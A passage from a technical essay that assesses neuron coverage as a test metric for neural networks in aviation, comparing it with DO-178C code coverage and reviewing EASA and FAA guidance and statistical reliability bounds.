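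The easier criteria have the opposite problem, since a tester who relies on them may stop too early. Usman and colleagues suggest that developers could shrink a test set if a smaller one achieves the same coverage. On LeNet-5, a tenth of the MNIST test set reaches the maximum neuron coverage. A random tenth would contain only about 72 of the 720 misclassified images, so a developer who kept only that tenth would discard about 650 known failures without changing the coverage.

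Kim and colleagues suggest concentrating on the neurons or layers responsible for faulty behaviour, but say that what would be lost by doing so still needs study. This narrower focus would make the target easier to reach, but the tester would first have to know which ones they are.

### What a coverage gap reveals

In avionics, the fourth premise gives coverage most of its value. Under DO-178C, code that the requirements-based tests did not reach prompts an investigation.

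Suppose an aircraft is required to sound a warning if it descends below 500 feet with its landing gear up. The code contains a branch that silences the warning when a maintenance switch is on. Tests written from the requirement never enter this branch, so the coverage report lists it as not executed, and an engineer looks for a requirement that explains it.

| What the engineer finds | What the engineer does |
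|---|---|
| A requirement for the switch exists, but the testers overlooked it | adds a test |
| Maintenance crews need the switch, but nobody wrote the requirement | adds the requirement and a test |
| The branch is left over from laboratory work | removes the branch |

For a neural network, the equivalent finding might be a neuron that no test activates. Usman and colleagues show one in a sample report from their tool, DNNCov. They comment that either the network does not need the neuron, so the developer can remove it, or the test set has not tested it properly. These explanations call for opposite actions, and the coverage report does not show which is right.

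In the toy network, the neuron $n_{2,2}$ has the sum $-2b$, so it outputs a positive value only when the second input, $b$, is negative. If no test has a negative $b$, the coverage report lists the neuron as uncovered. If $b$ is the brightness of a pixel, it cannot be negative, and removing the neuron would change nothing. But if $b$ is an aircraft's sideways distance from the runway centre line, the tests have missed everything on one side of the runway. Removing the neuron would then be a serious mistake, because for the input (0, −1) the second hidden layer would output 0, 0 and 0 instead of 0, 12 and 8.

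The tester needs to know what $b$ measures to choose between the two, and a tester who knows that could notice the missing negative values without looking at any neurons. In a realistic network, a neuron in a deep layer may depend on thousands of pixels, and there is no simple rule like "$b$ is negative".

An uncovered pair of neurons is even less informative. The pair may be impossible to cover, or the test set may lack two inputs that leave the other signs unchanged. No requirement specifies how $n_{2,1}$ should affect $n_{3,1}$, so the gap cannot reveal a missing requirement. Covering the pair does not show whether the effect was correct either, because the proxy oracle checks only the final label.

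Interpretability methods could restore part of the fourth premise. For example, a tester could look up the training images that activate an uncovered neuron most strongly. If they all show wet runways, the test set probably lacks wet runways, and the tester can add some. This works only if the neuron has one recognisable meaning and some training images activate it.

### How far the parallel with code coverage holds

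Defenders of neuron coverage can reasonably answer the weak correlations by pointing out that code coverage has the same problem, as Harel-Canada and colleagues themselves note. Standards for aircraft software still require code coverage, including MC/DC. If weak correlations do not disqualify MC/DC, rejecting neuron coverage because of them seems inconsistent.

This reply is right about the correlations. Correlation studies treat coverage as a score and test whether a suite with 80% coverage finds more defects than one with 70%. Avionics engineers use coverage mainly as a list of what their tests have missed. If tests reach 999 of 1,000 branches, what the remaining branch does matters much more than the 99.9%. A criterion could be useless for ranking test suites and still lead an engineer to the maintenance switch. So the correlation studies do not show that neuron coverage is useless as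 a check on thoroughness.

The parallel fails at the next step, when somebody has to investigate the gap. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that DO-178C assumes explicitly specified behaviour that engineers can trace to the code. They point out that people cannot interpret a network's weights, which limits any direct link between a requirement and its implementation.

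They also argue that structural coverage cannot distinguish good tests from bad ones, because every input exercises all neurons to some degree and a single test can achieve 100% coverage. This argument is fair for code coverage on a network but too strong for neuron coverage, since about a third of TinyTaxiNet's neurons stayed inactive throughout its test set. For such a network, the harder problem is that the tester cannot tell what the inactive neurons mean.

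The parallel is even weaker when a tool such as DeepConcolic generates tests to raise coverage, because high coverage then mainly shows that the generator worked. Following DO-178C more closely would mean writing tests from the network's intended operating conditions, measuring coverage afterwards and having engineers investigate every gap. Sun, Usman and their colleagues did not try this in their experiments, so it is unclear how often investigating the gaps would reveal anything useful.

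### What aviation guidance asks for

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes DO-178 and similar standards as insufficient for AI, because developers now work from data instead of requirements. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, began to fill the gap with a series of concept papers. Issue 02, from March 2024, sets objectives for verifying a trained model and uses the word "coverage" in several ways, none of which involves counting neurons:

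- Test cases should cover all of the requirements for the machine-learning component.
- Test data should cover the whole operational design domain (ODD), meaning the conditions in which the component is supposed to work.
- The evaluation of the model's performance should cover all pairs of ODD parameters.

Suppose the ODD of a runway camera has three times of day, four kinds of weather, two runway surfaces and three positions relative to the centre line. There are 72 full combinations but only 53 pairs of values, such as "night and fog". Each test covers six pairs at once, so a small test set could include them all. If "night and fog" is missing, the tester knows what to photograph, which isn't the case for an uncovered pair of neurons. Covering every pair can still miss a failure that occurs only at night, in fog and on concrete, and it can't help with a condition that nobody listed as a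 parameter.

EASA gives these checks part of the role that structural coverage has in ordinary software. They are meant to support confidence that the model has no unintended behaviour, and EASA expects methods for explaining the model to add to that confidence. It acknowledges that the overall process may not reveal enough about the inner design of complex models such as neural networks. EASA still expects the usual software assurance for the software that runs the trained network, so code coverage still has a role there.

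Much of the guidance is unfinished. The dates below come from a conference paper by EASA (2026), an announcement by EASA (2026) and the web page for *WG-114*, a working group of the European aviation standards body EUROCAE. The group and SAE International are writing a standard for machine learning, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 at SAE.

| Document | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
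| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | published in March 2024 |
| EASA NPA 2025-07, proposed specifications for trustworthy AI | published for consultation in November 2025 |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | published in June 2026; consultation ended on 12 August |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | draft, with publication planned for 31 December 2026 |

NPA 2025-07 responds to the EU's AI Act. A second proposal, planned for 2026 according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, is supposed to apply the NPA's general framework to particular areas of aviation. The joint standard has already been delayed. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from August 2025, gave June 2026 as the target. EUROCAE plans to publish supporting information and use cases in June 2027.

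According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the first version of the joint standard will cover only levels C and D, which are less critical than A and B, and EASA will not initially accept machine learning at levels A or B. So there is no agreed guidance yet for networks at level A, the only level where a neural counterpart of MC/DC would be the natural requirement.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has instead begun with individual projects. One is a small level D neural network by Collins Aerospace that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins described the network's design, operating conditions, training data, training process, and test results against its requirements. The FAA then approved a way for the company to show compliance.

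The FAA expects requirements and evidence for six characteristics: the model's precision, its behaviour inside and outside the ODD, its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, its sensitivity to changes in the input, and the completeness of the data. Usman and colleagues expected structural criteria to be more likely than other measures to enter certification, because they resemble established software metrics. So far, neither EASA's verification objectives nor the FAA's list supports this expectation.

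### Uses that survive, and uses that do not

Coverage can still expose a badly unbalanced dataset, such as one with images of only a single digit, if the criterion is not already saturated. If coverage drops suddenly after someone edits a test set, a tester should examine the images, because the coverage figure does not show what is missing.

Usman and colleagues also recommend counting how many tests meet each requirement, because activating a neuron once may not exercise its different behaviours. The idea is sensible, but their published counts look wrong. In suites of 1,000 images, no neuron has a count above 255, and the highest count for the clean suite at a threshold of zero is 232, which is the remainder when 1,000 is divided by 256. The counter probably went back to zero each time it passed 255. If so, a neuron active on all 1,000 images would appear less tested than one active on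 250.

Test generation is another reasonable use, because a failure counts however the tool found it. Coverage guidance found somewhat more adversarial examples in the testRNN experiments and many more in the DeepStellar ones. EASA recommends testing with adversarial inputs and mentions optimisation tools that could search for them. DeepConcolic does something similar with linear programming. But a developer should first check that coverage guidance finds failures that random changes or a plain attack would miss in the same computing time.

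Comparing test suites by coverage is defensible only when the suites are the same size and the tester uses the same network, criterion and threshold for both. Even then, coverage is a poor way to rank two ordinary suites, though it can distinguish a very narrow suite from a varied one.

Comparing networks by their coverage is not defensible. Usman and colleagues suggest that developers could choose between models for the same task by favouring the one with high coverage on most measures. By this rule, they would choose LeNet-1 over LeNet-5 in the study's own results, because it has higher coverage on eight of the 14 measures. But LeNet-1 is less accurate, at 90.6% compared with 92.8%.

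A coverage percentage is not evidence of reliability, which concerns how often a system fails in use. Coverage doesn't measure how often each kind of input occurs or whether the network handles it correctly, so a test suite can reach 100% coverage even if the network gets every answer wrong.

### Evidence for a reliability claim

The most direct evidence is the network's error rate on independent data that resembles its actual use. EASA wants applicants to bound the generalisation gap, the difference between the error measured during development and the error to expect in operation. One bound that it describes depends on the number of training examples $n$ and on the complexity $d$ of the type of model (its VC dimension). With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap is below

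$$\sqrt{\frac{d \log(2n/d) + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

For $n = 60{,}000$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this gives a bound of 0.64. A network with a training error of 1% might then have an error of up to 65% in use, so the bound is too loose to be useful. Lowering it to 0.01 would take about 1.2 billion training examples. EASA accepts that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks unless there is an unreasonable amount of data.

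A separate test set gives much tighter bounds, because they do not depend on the complexity of the model. With 10,000 independent test images, a standard result (Hoeffding's inequality) puts the measured error within 1.4 percentage points of the true error with 95% confidence. If a network passes $n$ independent tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below $p$ when

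$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05$$

Showing with 95% confidence that a network's failure rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 random tests with no failures, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million. Coverage is not part of the calculation, so a given number of these tests supports the same bound whether they activate 60% or 90% of the neurons.

These bounds hold only if the test data match the conditions of use, and they can hide a high error rate in a rare situation. If fog makes up 0.1% of the data, a network that fails every time in fog can still be 99.9% accurate. Testers can find such failures by deliberately covering the ODD and reporting results separately for each condition.

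An assurance case also needs evidence about disturbed inputs. EASA asks applicants to test the model's stability under expected disturbances, such as sensor noise, and its robustness in adverse conditions. Formal methods can prove that no disturbance within a given distance of an input changes the network's output. Neuron coverage cannot prove this, however high it is. According to EASA, though, formal methods still seem limited to the neighbourhoods of individual inputs, so a proof for 1,000 images provides little evidence about other images.

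No test set will include everything that happens in service, so some of the evidence has to come from operation. EASA wants systems to report a confidence level for their outputs and operators to monitor for falling performance and changes in the input data. A network that detects unfamiliar conditions and hands over to a pilot can be acceptable with a higher error rate than one that acts alone, as long as the pilot has time to respond.

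Structural coverage could play a larger part in safety assurance if it helped identify misleading error rates. To test this, researchers could draw many test sets of equal size, some narrow and some varied, and record each one's coverage and error rate. They could then compare these error rates with the network's error rate on a much larger sample from real use. If the high-coverage sets gave consistently better estimates, even after accounting for how well each set covered the operational design domain, coverage would add useful evidence to an assurance case. Tests on real faults would help too, but Kim and colleagues note that there is still no comprehensive benchmark of such faults in neural networks.
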